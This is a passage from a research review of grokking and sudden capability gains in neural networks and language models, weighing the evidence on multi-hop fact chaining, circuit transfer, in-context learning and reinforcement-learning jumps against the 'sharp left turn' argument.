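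After a long delay, the network quickly learns to chain more facts, but they are all the same kind of fact about the same 200 entities. For chains of up to 19 hops, it had training examples of every length.

The weight-sharing result also suggests that the failure on reserved facts matters less for large language models that write out their steps. If a model writes "Michelle" before it answers, the second hop becomes a question about a single fact, which its lower layers can answer. Today's systems usually do this on hard problems, so the limits of a single pass probably constrain them less than they constrain the networks in these experiments.

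### Changing the data instead

A standard transformer can also apply the rule to the reserved facts if its training data put every fact where the upper layers will need it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained the network on each single fact a second time with a blank symbol in front, which moves the fact's relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. They added no new two-hop questions. On a smaller world with 200 entities and 20 relations, the network answered all the reserved questions correctly after a delay like that in grokking.

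It did so only when the researchers gave the new format to the ordinary facts as well as the reserved ones. They suggest that the ordinary facts link the new format to two-hop questions, because the network trains on them in both, and that it can then treat reserved facts in the new format the same way. In the original world with 2,000 entities, accuracy on reserved questions began to rise but didn't reach 100% in the training steps they could run.

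So a network with the standard design can avoid this failure. But the researchers had to know which facts the network would later need in second position, and in this case they gave it all of them. Claim 1 concerns domains that developers did not prepare the system for, so no one would have arranged the data this way.

A network can answer reserved questions correctly without having learned to chain facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding training examples that map each entity to itself lets networks answer reserved two-hop questions. But it also reports that the networks tend to go straight from the subject to the answer, skipping the intermediate step. Venuto and Venuto tried a similar method on their more complicated task, without any two-hop training questions, and accuracy stayed at zero.

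The limit also appears in ordinary language. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained models to answer two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Some people appeared in two-hop training texts, and the rest only in plain biographies. Across nine ways of writing the two-hop texts, the best accuracy on new questions about people in those texts was 76% for a GPT-2 model and 78% for a Llama-style one. For everyone else, two-hop accuracy was at most about 2%.

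Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to two-hop texts is necessary for this kind of reasoning. The experiments with shared weights show that this is not true in general, although it may well hold for standard transformers trained in the usual way. The models that Karmim and colleagues studied were not grokking, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the architecture would help.

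### A late jump without a new path

In Wang and colleagues' standard network, grokking built the second half of the circuit, which matches the account of grokking from modular addition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that something different happens when a network with shared weights learns to chain reserved facts.

They used the same world of 2,000 entities, with 18 two-hop training questions for every ordinary fact. Wang and colleagues had found that more two-hop questions per fact shorten the delay. At 18, the network trained by He and colleagues reached 96.7% on unseen ordinary questions before it had finished fitting its training data, so those questions showed no delay. He and colleagues study the delay on reserved facts.

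The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity began to appear reliably in its middle layers when it processed questions held out of training. It then learned to turn the bridge entity into the right answer, and accuracy levelled off after about a million steps.

For comparison, they trained another network with extra questions that put each reserved fact in both positions, always paired with an ordinary fact. The extra questions included none of the test questions. This network took about 300,000 steps. Whenever it answered a test question correctly, the bridge entity was visible in its middle layers, as in the network that took a million steps. The two networks also performed alike when the researchers later taught them new facts.

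He and colleagues conclude that the path for chaining ordinary facts forms early, and that the long delay is the time it takes to connect the reserved facts to that path. On this account, the late gain comes from extending an existing method to more facts rather than learning a new one.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests heavily on the logit lens. Ye and colleagues could use the lens to decode the bridge entity from ordinary facts in about 92% of cases while their network was still memorizing and couldn't answer unseen two-hop questions at all. Decoding the bridge entity therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Two networks with the same decodable bridge entity could still differ in what they do next, and their similar performance on new facts is better evidence that they don't differ.

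He and colleagues' result is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' account of the standard network. With fewer two-hop questions in training, the network memorizes its answers first and has to build the path later, whereas with many, the path is there almost from the start. Both cases are called "grokking" because accuracy rises late in both.

### Fake grokking

He and colleagues also trained a network on extra questions that put reserved facts only in second position. Its accuracy on reserved questions rose long after it had fitted its training data, as in grokking, but the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers when it answered. They call this late rise without the path fake grokking.

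The missing bridge entity is not conclusive on its own, because a network can represent an intermediate step in a form that the logit lens can't read. Ye and colleagues found that their network came to use such forms more, even when they gave it an incentive to use readable ones. In a second test, which strengthens the case, He and colleagues taught the fake-grokked network new facts. It memorized them but couldn't chain them with old ones, whereas the network with the visible path partly could.

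This network ends with high accuracy on the original test, unlike the one trained on handwritten digits, and its weakness appears only when the facts change. Someone who saw only its accuracy curve could not tell it from the network with the visible path.

### Teaching the network new facts

The most direct test is to give a trained network facts that were absent from its original training. He and colleagues invented 2,000 such facts, each linking a known entity to a target entity by a known relation. They then continued training the network on these facts, 8,000 old facts, and the two-hop questions that the old facts could answer. If the network has learned to chain facts, it should be able to combine the new ones too, much as a person who learns a friend's new address can immediately say where the friend's husband lives, if the couple lives together.

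When a new fact came first, the network with the proper path found the bridge entity and completed the second hop immediately. When a new fact came second, it still found the right bridge entity but failed to reach the answer. He and colleagues conclude that the network would need either another long period of training or many more examples that use the new facts.

This is surprising in a network with shared weights, since the same layers hold a fact for both positions. Sharing weights evidently lets a network use any fact in second position, but the connection still takes time to form. The fine-tuned network learns in the same order as the original, on a smaller scale, with the first hop working long before the second.

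He and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with shared weights. They also say they couldn't search thoroughly for other training mixtures that produce fake grokking, because each run takes over a million steps. All the facts in their study are arbitrary, so the network could not have guessed a new one from the others, as people often can in a real field.

### What decides the reach

On the capability side of the sharp left turn, these experiments partly support both the critic and the defender. The critic was right that a delayed jump doesn't bring broad generalization. After such a jump, one network still couldn't chain 2,000 facts it had learned perfectly well, and a larger network of the same design did no better. If scale doesn't take a network from level 1 to level 2 in these small worlds, a defender needs a specific reason to expect scale to produce level 5.

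The defender can reply that reach can extend beyond level 1. Sharing weights, choosing a task that allows parallel lookups or presenting the facts differently raised it from zero to nearly complete. A design change could do the same for a much more capable system, and the developers might not expect it, because accuracy on ordinary questions looks the same with and without shared weights. The gain would still extend only to what the system had already learned. These experiments don't show a network chaining facts it doesn't have or switching to another kind of reasoning.

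He and colleagues' account matters more for the argument about mechanisms. If a late gain can come from connecting more facts to an existing path, then a jump in performance isn't a sign that a new mechanism has taken over. In that case, a safety tool that reads the path would keep working through the jump, which is better for developers than the replacement the defender describes. But the tool wouldn't warn them of the jump, because they could understand the path completely and still not know which of the system's facts were about to become usable through it.

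## Do networks that grokked one function carry over to others?

A network that chains facts performs one function, no matter how many facts it can chain. At level 3 the function is new, as when a network that has learned modular addition has to do modular subtraction. Most experiments on this measure whether a network learns a second function faster, or from fewer examples, because it already knows another. Only a few test whether a network can perform a new function with no further training, which is closer to what Claim 1 requires.

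### Moving parts between networks

A network that has grokked addition stores numbers as positions on circles, and the same positions ought to be useful for subtraction. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested ideas like this by moving parts between one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They divided each network into an embedding, which turns symbols into vectors, a block, which combines the vectors, and a last layer, which reads out the answer. After a network had grokked one operation, they copied its embedding or its block into a new network, froze the copy so that training couldn't change it, and trained the rest on another operation.

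Addition and subtraction embeddings sped up grokking in each other's tasks. A multiplication embedding hindered both tasks, and addition and subtraction embeddings hindered multiplication. Addition and multiplication blocks helped with each other's tasks, but a subtraction block did not help with any task, including subtraction.

That last result shows that a failed transplant doesn't prove that two functions have nothing in common. The block came from a network that could already subtract, so it contained what the task needs, but the new network had to learn an embedding that suited the frozen block and apparently didn't find one. The failed embedding transplants are slightly stronger evidence, because networks grokked all three operations even with a frozen embedding of random numbers. An embedding from multiplication was worse for learning addition than a random one.

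Furuta and colleagues then tried more complicated expressions. Each percentage below is the smallest share of the table that a network had to train on to grok.

| Expression | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition block | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | Never | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% | Never | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | Never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
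| a² − b | 40% | 40% | 30% | Never | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | Never | Never | Never |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | Never | 70% | Never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The parts helped most with the simplest expressions, partly because some of these are just the addition or multiplication table relabeled. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so 2a + 3b is the addition table with its rows and columns renamed. Similarly, ab + b equals (a + 1) × b, which is the multiplication table with its rows renamed, even though it looks like a level 4 problem because the formula contains both operations.

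No renaming turns a³ + ab into either table, and every transplanted part failed on it, including the two from subtraction. For a² − b², a network trained from scratch needed 30% of the table, while networks with a transplanted part needed between 40% and 70%. So a part that suits one function can evidently make it harder for a network to learn another.

Training on several functions at once gave mixed results too. One network learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together, but it needed a larger share of each table than a network that learned only one. Adding the easier a² + b² and (a + b)² to the training mix helped a network generalize on the harder a² + ab + b².

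### A better-matched transplant

Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, had more success with blocks. They expected this to work because, for any operation where order doesn't matter, a network can look up a vector for each input, add the two vectors and decode the sum. Only the lookup and the decoding depend on the operation.

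Multiplication modulo 7 shows how this can be true. The powers of 3 include every nonzero number: 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5 and 3⁶ = 1. To multiply 2 by 4, a network can look up their exponents, 2 and 4, add them to get 6, and decode 6 as 1, which is correct because 8 is 1 modulo 7. The middle step is addition, so a block that has learned to add should be useful for multiplying once the new network has learned the right lookup.

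Park and colleagues trained on 5,000 of the 9,409 cells modulo 97 and counted the steps until accuracy on the other cells passed 99%.

| Function | Source of the block | Steps from scratch | Steps with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | Addition | 20,367 | 3,939 |
| a + b | Multiplication | 11,647 | 1,087 |
| a ÷ b | Subtraction | 35,543 | 4,115 |
| a − b | Division | 38,879 | 2,115 |
| (a + b)³ | Addition | Stuck at 77% accuracy | 479 |

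The runs vary a lot, and these averages leave out the steps spent training the first network. Learning addition and then multiplication takes about 15,600 steps in total, modestly fewer than the 20,400 for multiplication alone. Learning multiplication first to speed up addition takes more steps in total than learning addition alone.

Using a block from a network trained on addition, Park and colleagues' network learned (a + b)³ in 479 steps, whereas in Furuta and colleagues' experiments such a block prevented the network from ever learning the function. Park and colleagues call the theoretical basis of that earlier work questionable. But their own networks also had two layers in the block, and extra embedding layers that could learn a more complicated lookup. Whether a part transfers probably depends on how flexible the rest of the new network is, as well as on how similar the functions are.

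Embeddings also helped networks learn longer sums. A network trained from scratch on 10,000 of the 912,673 possible sums of three numbers reached 32% accuracy, while one that started with the embedding from two-number addition passed 99% after about 29,000 steps. An embedding from addition helped in the same way with small systems of equations, such as finding B from 2 + A = 5 and A + 4 = B.

In the most interesting variation, the three-number sums in training contained only the numbers from 0 to 79. A network trained from scratch reached 26%, while one with the transferred embedding learned the task after about 61,000 steps. If the test questions used all 97 numbers, as the description suggests, about 44% of them contained a number that had appeared in training only in two-number sums. The transfer would then have produced level 2 generalization as well as a head start, although the network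 still had to train on thousands of three-number sums.

### Transferring the way of learning

A learning method might transfer better than a circuit. *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a small auxiliary network alongside the main one. The auxiliary network adjusts the gradient, the set of suggested weight changes that training computes at each step. It learns to make adjustments that improve the main network's performance on a small, reserved part of the data. With these adjustments, the main network learned subtraction about three times as fast as with standard training. It also learned (ac + bd − e) modulo 7 in 1,896 steps, a function it failed to learn in a million steps of standard training.

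Zhou and colleagues then reused auxiliary networks from other tasks to train a main network on subtraction. The delay between memorizing and generalizing was still obvious, even when the auxiliary network came from the hard five-variable task, which also involves subtraction. They call the transfer surprisingly low and suspect that each auxiliary network had adapted to the gradients of a single task. The subset of data that guided it came only from that task, so its training did not favour methods that work on other tasks.

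### Learning a function from a prompt

Training a network on many functions at once favors learning a more general method. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a method appears. Every task has the form z = ax + by modulo 29, and each choice of a and b is a different task, which makes 29 × 29 = 841 tasks.

A prompt is a sequence of up to 32 solved examples from one task, each giving x, y and z but not a or b. The network has to predict every z from the examples before it, so this is a test of in-context learning.

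The researchers held out some of the tasks and some of the pairs of x and y, so they could test four cases separately: training tasks on familiar pairs, training tasks on new pairs, new tasks on familiar pairs, and new tasks on new pairs. The last is the hardest, and it is a level 3 test with no further training.

Suppose that a = 3 and b = 5, and that the prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) → 13 and (4, 1) → 17. A person could find a and b by solving two equations:

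1. The examples mean that a + 2b = 13 and 4a + b = 17, modulo 29.
2. From the first equation, a = 13 − 2b.
3. Putting that into the second gives 52 − 7b = 17, so 7b = 35 and b = 5.
4. Then a = 13 − 10 = 3.

For the new pair (6, 5), the answer is 3 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 43, which wraps around to 14.

The networks appear to get the answer without finding a and b. The two methods that He and colleagues identified both build the new answer from old ones.

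- **Ratio matching** works when the new pair is a multiple of a pair in the prompt. The pair (15, 1) is 15 times (1, 2), because 30 wraps around to 1. The answer is therefore 15 × 13 = 195, which wraps around to 21. The formula agrees: 45 + 5 = 50, which is also 21.
- **Modular regression** combines several examples. The pair (6, 5) is twice (1, 2) plus once (4, 1), so the answer is 2 × 13 + 17 = 43, or 14.

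Ratio matching is the weaker method because it works only when an example's pair is a multiple of the question's pair. Apart from (0, 0), the possible pairs fall into 30 families of such multiples, so ten random examples include one from the right family only about 29% of the time, and 31 examples only about 65% of the time. Modular regression can answer every question from two examples in different families.

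Networks needed at least two blocks to solve any unseen tasks. Two-block networks used ratio matching at every prompt length, which made them less accurate. Four-block networks used ratio matching on short prompts but switched to modular regression once the prompt had about ten examples, which gave nearly perfect answers on unseen tasks. On long prompts, they were also robust to wrong answers in the prompt, even when about 40% of the examples were wrong.

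Both methods rest on the kind of circular representation that networks learn for a single operation. One part of the two-block network arranged pairs of numbers on a circle of circles, with each number written as a power of 27 and ordered by its exponent. This turns multiplication into a rotation, as in the example modulo 7. The pattern was much less clear in networks that had trained on fewer tasks and couldn't solve new ones.

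### From a list of tasks to a method

The number of training tasks mostly determined whether a network could solve new ones. With few tasks, a six-block network seemed to memorize them, using the examples to recognize which known task it faced and then applying that task to the new pair. With 256 or more training tasks, about 30% of the total, it could solve tasks it hadn't trained on. He et al. think the network can't store that many tasks, so it has to calculate from the examples instead.

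Accuracy on the training tasks fell as the ability to solve new ones appeared, most of all in two-block networks, so this change would be visible in the training score, unlike the one in ordinary grokking. Most of the evidence compares networks trained on different numbers of tasks, so it doesn't show a single network suddenly switching from memorized tasks to a general solution, although the researchers describe networks that learn the training tasks before they find the general solution.

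The general method didn't always last. In six-block networks trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued, so stopping at the right point would have kept a network that did better on new tasks. Some four-block networks also lost the ability. With 512 tasks, it was stable. He and colleagues attribute the loss to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, in which larger networks have enough capacity for the memorizing circuits to prevail. This reverses the usual order of grokking, in which a network memorizes first and generalizes later.

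Training also took careful setup. The researchers chose training tasks in sets of four that shared coefficients, such as (2, 3), (2, 7), (5, 3) and (5, 7), so that the network could build on what it had learned. Each batch had the same number of examples from every task and used the same pairs of x and y across tasks. The researchers couldn't get the network to learn without arranging the batches this way.

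Qchohi and Rossi (2026) independently reproduced the main finding in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They trained six-layer networks on the same kind of tasks, with four random starts for each setting. New tasks on familiar pairs became solvable at 256 tasks. New tasks on new pairs required the highest task counts and a carefully chosen share of the pairs for training, and the result varied with the training method. The ability is therefore real but less robust than the original result might suggest. No follow-up seems to have tested whether it fades in deeper networks.

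Qchohi and Rossi also measured how much a network's predictions vary across different plausible settings of its weights. This variation peaked before accuracy rose and fell sharply once the network generalized. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, so it could warn developers of abilities they don't know how to test. The evidence so far comes from small networks and a simplified mathematical model, and the researchers advise caution about extending the results to anything more complex.

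### How close this comes to a general learner

The switch from a list of special-purpose solutions to modular regression is the closest toy version of Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion that training could replace a system's heuristics with a general learning procedure. A network that has learned modular regression can take examples of an unfamiliar function and produce answers for that function. It can handle hundreds of tasks it was never trained on, with no change to its weights. Neither the transplanted parts nor the networks that chain facts can do anything comparable.

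However, the procedure covers only functions of the form ax + by. Modular regression assumes that when two pairs are added, their answers add too, which is false for most other functions. Suppose the prompt came from z = xy, with examples (1, 2) → 2 and (4, 1) → 4. For their sum, (5, 3), modular regression would give 6, but the right answer is 15. More examples would not help, because the method can fit only rules of the form ax + by.

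He and colleagues also trained each network on a single modulus, but later work has varied the modulus. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained networks to continue sequences in which each number is a times the previous number, plus c, modulo m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 8, 11, 10. When m was fixed, a one-layer network could continue sequences with unseen values of a and c. When m varied too, networks with at least three layers could continue sequences with unseen moduli, apparently by first estimating m from the sequence.

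The ability to handle an unseen modulus appeared suddenly and late in training. Tao and colleagues describe this as grokking, but training accuracy jumped at the same time on long sequences that the network couldn't solve by copying. The network had not yet fitted its training data, so this isn't grokking in the narrow sense. It is a better example of a general ability appearing abruptly than any addition-table experiment, and anyone watching the training scores would have seen it, as with the drop in training accuracy at Maryland.

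A sequel, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), extends the result to generators that scramble their output. Networks again generalized to unseen values of a and c, but for larger moduli they needed longer prompts and a curriculum (training on easier cases first). The required prompt length grew with the square root of the modulus, so quadrupling the modulus roughly doubled the numbers needed in the prompt.

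Another extension removes the fixed symbols, which give a network no basis for handling a number missing from its addition table. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gave symbols new meanings in every prompt, so the network had to work out from the examples what each one stood for. The networks were nearly perfect, and they also succeeded on unseen groups. A group is a set with an operation that behaves much like modular addition. The networks used several techniques, such as copying the answer to a + b when asked for b + a, and spotting the element that leaves others unchanged. These tasks cover a wider family than the linear functions, but all of them are still small algebraic tables.

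The remaining difficulty is that the researchers choose the range of tasks. The 841 tasks in the Maryland study form a table, with a along one side and b along the other, and the 256 training tasks fill 30% of its cells. Each value of a appears in an average of nine training tasks. An unseen task is therefore a new pairing of coefficients the network has already seen, much as a held-out sum is a new pairing of numbers it has already seen. A critic could fairly call this interpolation between tasks.

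That description leaves out an important fact: the network is never given the coefficients and has to work out its answers from the examples. Modular regression would work just as well for a coefficient that no training task had used. But the network learned the method only when the training mix was varied enough to make a list impractical, and it needed more tasks for larger primes. The unseen moduli that Tao and colleagues tested were likewise surrounded by familiar ones. To test a network on modulus 2,048, they trained it on hundreds of other moduli up to 2,457.

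## How far did a sudden gain in a language model carry?

The networks described so far were small and had learned only their training task. A language model starts a new task with broad general knowledge, so a late jump in its performance might generalize further. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that both reports an abrupt gain in a language model and tests how far that gain generalizes.

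### Learning from a score

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a checking program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model is never shown a correct answer. In the version they used, called GRPO, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of the 16 answers are right and score 1, the average is 0.125, so each right answer scores 0.875 above average and each wrong one 0.125 below. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group.

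This makes it hard for a model to learn to solve problems it never solves by luck. Pass@K is the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. When it is zero even for a large K such as 128, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score has almost no successes to learn from. In 2025, Yue and others found that models trained this way beat their original versions on a single attempt, but that the originals did as well or better when both had many attempts. Skeptics concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

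A score of zero at K = 128 is strong evidence that a model can't solve the problems, but not proof. With 100 test problems, it means no success in 12,800 attempts. A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would still get that result about 28% of the time.

### The jump

Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game, to create problems that no model could have seen. Robots arrive carrying a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others. The researchers replaced the game's picture grid with their own small programming language, which has two kinds of machine. A puller removes tape from the front of the strip and routes the robot according to the tape's colour, and a painter adds tape to the end.

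The main experiment used one family of these puzzles, called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours. For the run blue, red, red, red (BRRR), a correct factory keeps track of how much of the run it has just seen:

| Matched so far | If the next piece is blue | If the next piece is red |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | Nothing |
| B | B | BR |
| BR | B | BRR |
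| BRR | B | Accept |

On the tape BRBRRR, the factory matches B, then BR, falls back to B at the second blue piece, then completes the run. Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion weights. The factory it wrote rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, and so would have rejected this tape. The model's pass@128 on the HAS family was zero.

The researchers tried three ways of rewarding the model, using 742 training puzzles.

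1. With a pass-or-fail reward, where a factory scores 1 only if it passes every test, the model made no progress.
2. With partial credit for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its factories fully correct. One likely reason is that partial credit rewards useless answers. If six of ten tests call for rejection, a factory that rejects every robot scores 0.6.
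3. With partial credit first and the pass-or-fail reward afterwards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 answers, so the model wrote about 345,000 factories during the flat stretch, and over 99% of them failed. After the jump, it also solved essentially all of the 100 test puzzles, which required other runs of colours.

Sun and colleagues saw similar curves with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, and on another family of puzzles, in which the factory must recognize a repeating pattern. On those puzzles, the success rate later collapsed when training continued, so a sudden gain can be lost, as in ungrokking.

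The staged rewards didn't always work. In the PREPEND family, the factory must put new tape at the front of the strip, although painters can only add to the end. Partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no factory was fully correct.

The researchers describe the jump as the discovery of a new strategy. The one failed answer they print in full makes this less clear, because in it the model already proposes a machine that tracks how much of the run it has matched. The model gets the details wrong, mainly what to do after a mismatch. One answer can't settle this, but here the model seems to have had the strategy and been unable to carry it out. All the tasks in the family also use the same standard method of searching text, written in an unfamiliar language.

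### Three tests of reach

Sun and colleagues used a separate experiment, with different problems, to test how far a gain carried. The model's ability to solve HAS puzzles jumped from zero, but the researchers tested that ability only on more HAS puzzles. In the separate experiment, the model had the tested ability to a small extent at the start.

In the BouncingSim problems, the model writes a Python function that predicts where a ball will be at a given time as it bounces inside a container. In one problem, the container is a triangle turning at 0.17 radians per second, and the "ball" is a triangle that starts at the centre, moving at about 220 metres per second. The model trained on 6,000 scenes at the lowest difficulty. They came from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container, gravity or several balls. The reward was pass-or-fail throughout.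 For about 200 steps, the model solved almost none of the training problems. Then its success rate on them jumped to about 70%.

The three tests of reach are as follows.

- **Exploratory:** the same families with harder settings. A gravity scene from the training set has a container with three or four sides, very slight gravity and a ball moving at 200 to 400 metres per second. A hard one has a smaller container with seven or eight sides, gravity that pulls at an angle, and a ball moving at 800 to 1,000.
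- **Compositional:** two complications at once, after training on each separately. For example, a ball falls under gravity inside a container that is itself moving.
- **Transformative:** scenes with a special structure that calls for a different approach, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

For the transformative test, the researchers proved when such a path occurs. In one example, a hexagon sits inside a larger one with the same centre, and their sides are 86.6 metres apart. A ball that leaves one side at a right angle at 200 metres per second reaches the other hexagon in 0.433 seconds. If both hexagons turn by exactly 60 degrees in that time, each side has moved into its neighbour's position when the ball arrives. The ball therefore travels back and forth along one line, making a round trip every 0.87 seconds, and anyone who notices this can find its position at any time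 by division.

These are the results after training, with each test placed on the five levels of generalization.

| Test | Level | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes at the training difficulty | 1 | 70–85% |
| Exploratory, easy | 2 | 50–75% |
| Exploratory, medium | 2 | 15–50% |
| Exploratory, hard | 2 | Below 10% |
| Compositional | 4 | 60–70% on the combinations they highlight |
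| Transformative | 4 | Near zero |

The compositional result is the best evidence in this area that a sudden gain can extend beyond the training problems. Before training, the model wrote almost no correct programs for problems that combined complications. Afterwards, with no further tuning, it did nearly as well on them as on problems with a single complication. By contrast, the networks that learned to chain facts could not even apply their rule to facts they knew. Sun and colleagues think code makes such combinations easier, because a program can handle two complications by joining two pieces of simulation code, without any new idea.

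The exploratory scores are less encouraging. The model did better on a new combination at low difficulty than on a familiar complication at high difficulty, even though the combination counts as a higher level of novelty. The levels describe what is new about a problem, and a problem that is new in a minor way can still be very hard.

The meaning of the transformative failure is less clear. An accurate simulator would get the repeating path right without detecting the repetition, so these scenes don't strictly require a different method. The checker tolerates some error in position, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain scores near zero. The programs probably had a flaw that ordinary scenes seldom expose. Whatever the cause, the model didn't find the shortcut, and its usual method didn't work.

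All of these tests stay within one kind of task, so none of them is at level 5. The closest to a cross-task test used Manufactoria puzzles, where researchers tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzle families. Practice on repeating patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on a similarly difficult family, where the factory reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, did not. Even within one small programming language, a skill helped only with problems that had a similar structure.

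### Whether this is grokking

Sun and colleagues say theirs is the first demonstration that grokking can emerge when reinforcement learning fine-tunes a large language model. It isn't grokking in the narrow sense used here, in which a model fits its training data and generalizes only after a delay. Their curves plot success on the training problems, and the model was failing those problems during the flat stretch, so the delay came before it could do the task at all.

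The broader term "phase transition" fits better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, whether or not the two change together.

The distinction matters for the sharp left turn in two ways. Grokking is worrying partly because the training score looks the same before and after the mechanism changes, but anyone watching the reward would have seen this jump. Grokking also involves one circuit replacing another. Sun and colleagues did not look inside their model, so their results could reflect either a new circuit or an existing one that became reliable enough to produce a complete program.

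A language model that memorizes its training text and generalizes later would be a closer match to grokking proper. Li (2026), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studies that transition using measures taken from the training data alone, and reports that these measures track the model's performance on other tasks.

### Why the score stays flat

A long flat stretch followed by a jump can occur without a hidden change of method. In the simplest case, a model chooses between a method that works, with probability p, and one that fails. Under plain reinforcement learning, p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². One factor of p arises because the model seldom tries the working method when p is small, so it seldom gets a reward to learn from. The other arises because a small change in the weights barely moves a probability close to zero.

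Under this formula, the model's success rate takes about 905 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 95 to rise from 1% to 10%, and 13 to rise from 10% to 50%. The model spends 89% of that time below 1%, where a plot of its success rate looks flat. GRPO differs in its details but has the same feedback, since more successes give the model more to learn from.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyze a more realistic case, in which a problem consists of many steps in a row. Their simplified transformer can already carry out any single step and has to learn which instruction to apply next. If Δ is roughly the probability that it gets a step right, after allowing for lucky guesses, then its chance of solving a problem with L steps is close to Δ^L.

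| Δ | Problems with 5 steps | Problems with 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% |

Training on short problems keeps improving Δ after the model solves nearly all of them, but more and more slowly, because few errors are left to learn from. If the next problems are much longer, the model's success rate on them stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. If the training set includes lengths in between, the success rate at each length rises sharply soon after the rate at the previous length does.

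Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained language models to multiply. Models trained on closely spaced lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, learned them one after another. When the gaps between lengths were wide, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time, and accuracy on the longest never rose above zero. A four-billion-parameter model trained on a single length between four and six digits could also multiply numbers of up to nine digits, but did much worse beyond that.

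On this account, a sudden gain comes from one method becoming steadily more reliable. This is closer to Krakovna and colleagues' idea that one missing piece holds back many existing skills than to circuit replacement. It also means that developers can often smooth out the jump by choosing training problems with no large gaps in difficulty, if they know what makes a problem harder.

### Predicting which runs jump

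If a jump depends on rare successes, counting them should help to predict it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a small text game, using models of about ten million weights. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better bet. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could control how often the games showed a switch at the right moment before they applied reinforcement learning.

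When switches to the alternative tool were rare, runs tended to learn to switch on all nine test obstacles or on none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The sudden gain therefore extended to an obstacle where training had never rewarded switching, although that obstacle was very similar to ones where it had.

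The best predictor of a jump was the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The researchers could estimate this number from the original model before reinforcement learning began. About 10 such groups gave a one in ten chance of a jump, 35 gave an even chance, and 80 gave a nine in ten chance. At one level of rarity, no run had learned to switch. The count predicted that about 15 of 20 runs would succeed with longer training, and 15 did.

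This fits the HAS result, where pass-or-fail rewards did not work until partial credit had made some successes likely, though nobody seems to have checked the count on that model. The finding is good news for forecasting, but it has a serious limitation because the count requires knowing which action to look for, and Claim 1 is about abilities that developers did not think to test.

### What has held up since

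The ML Anthology index lists the study by Sun and colleagues under ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. No independent group seems to have repeated the Manufactoria experiment. Sun and colleagues write in a blog post that reinforcement learning can discover something new "but only when trained wisely".

Ordinary training apparently doesn't meet that condition often. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they had before reinforcement learning. He counted a problem as new if the original model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up when he resampled or read the answers. Most of the improvement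 came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems the original could already solve.

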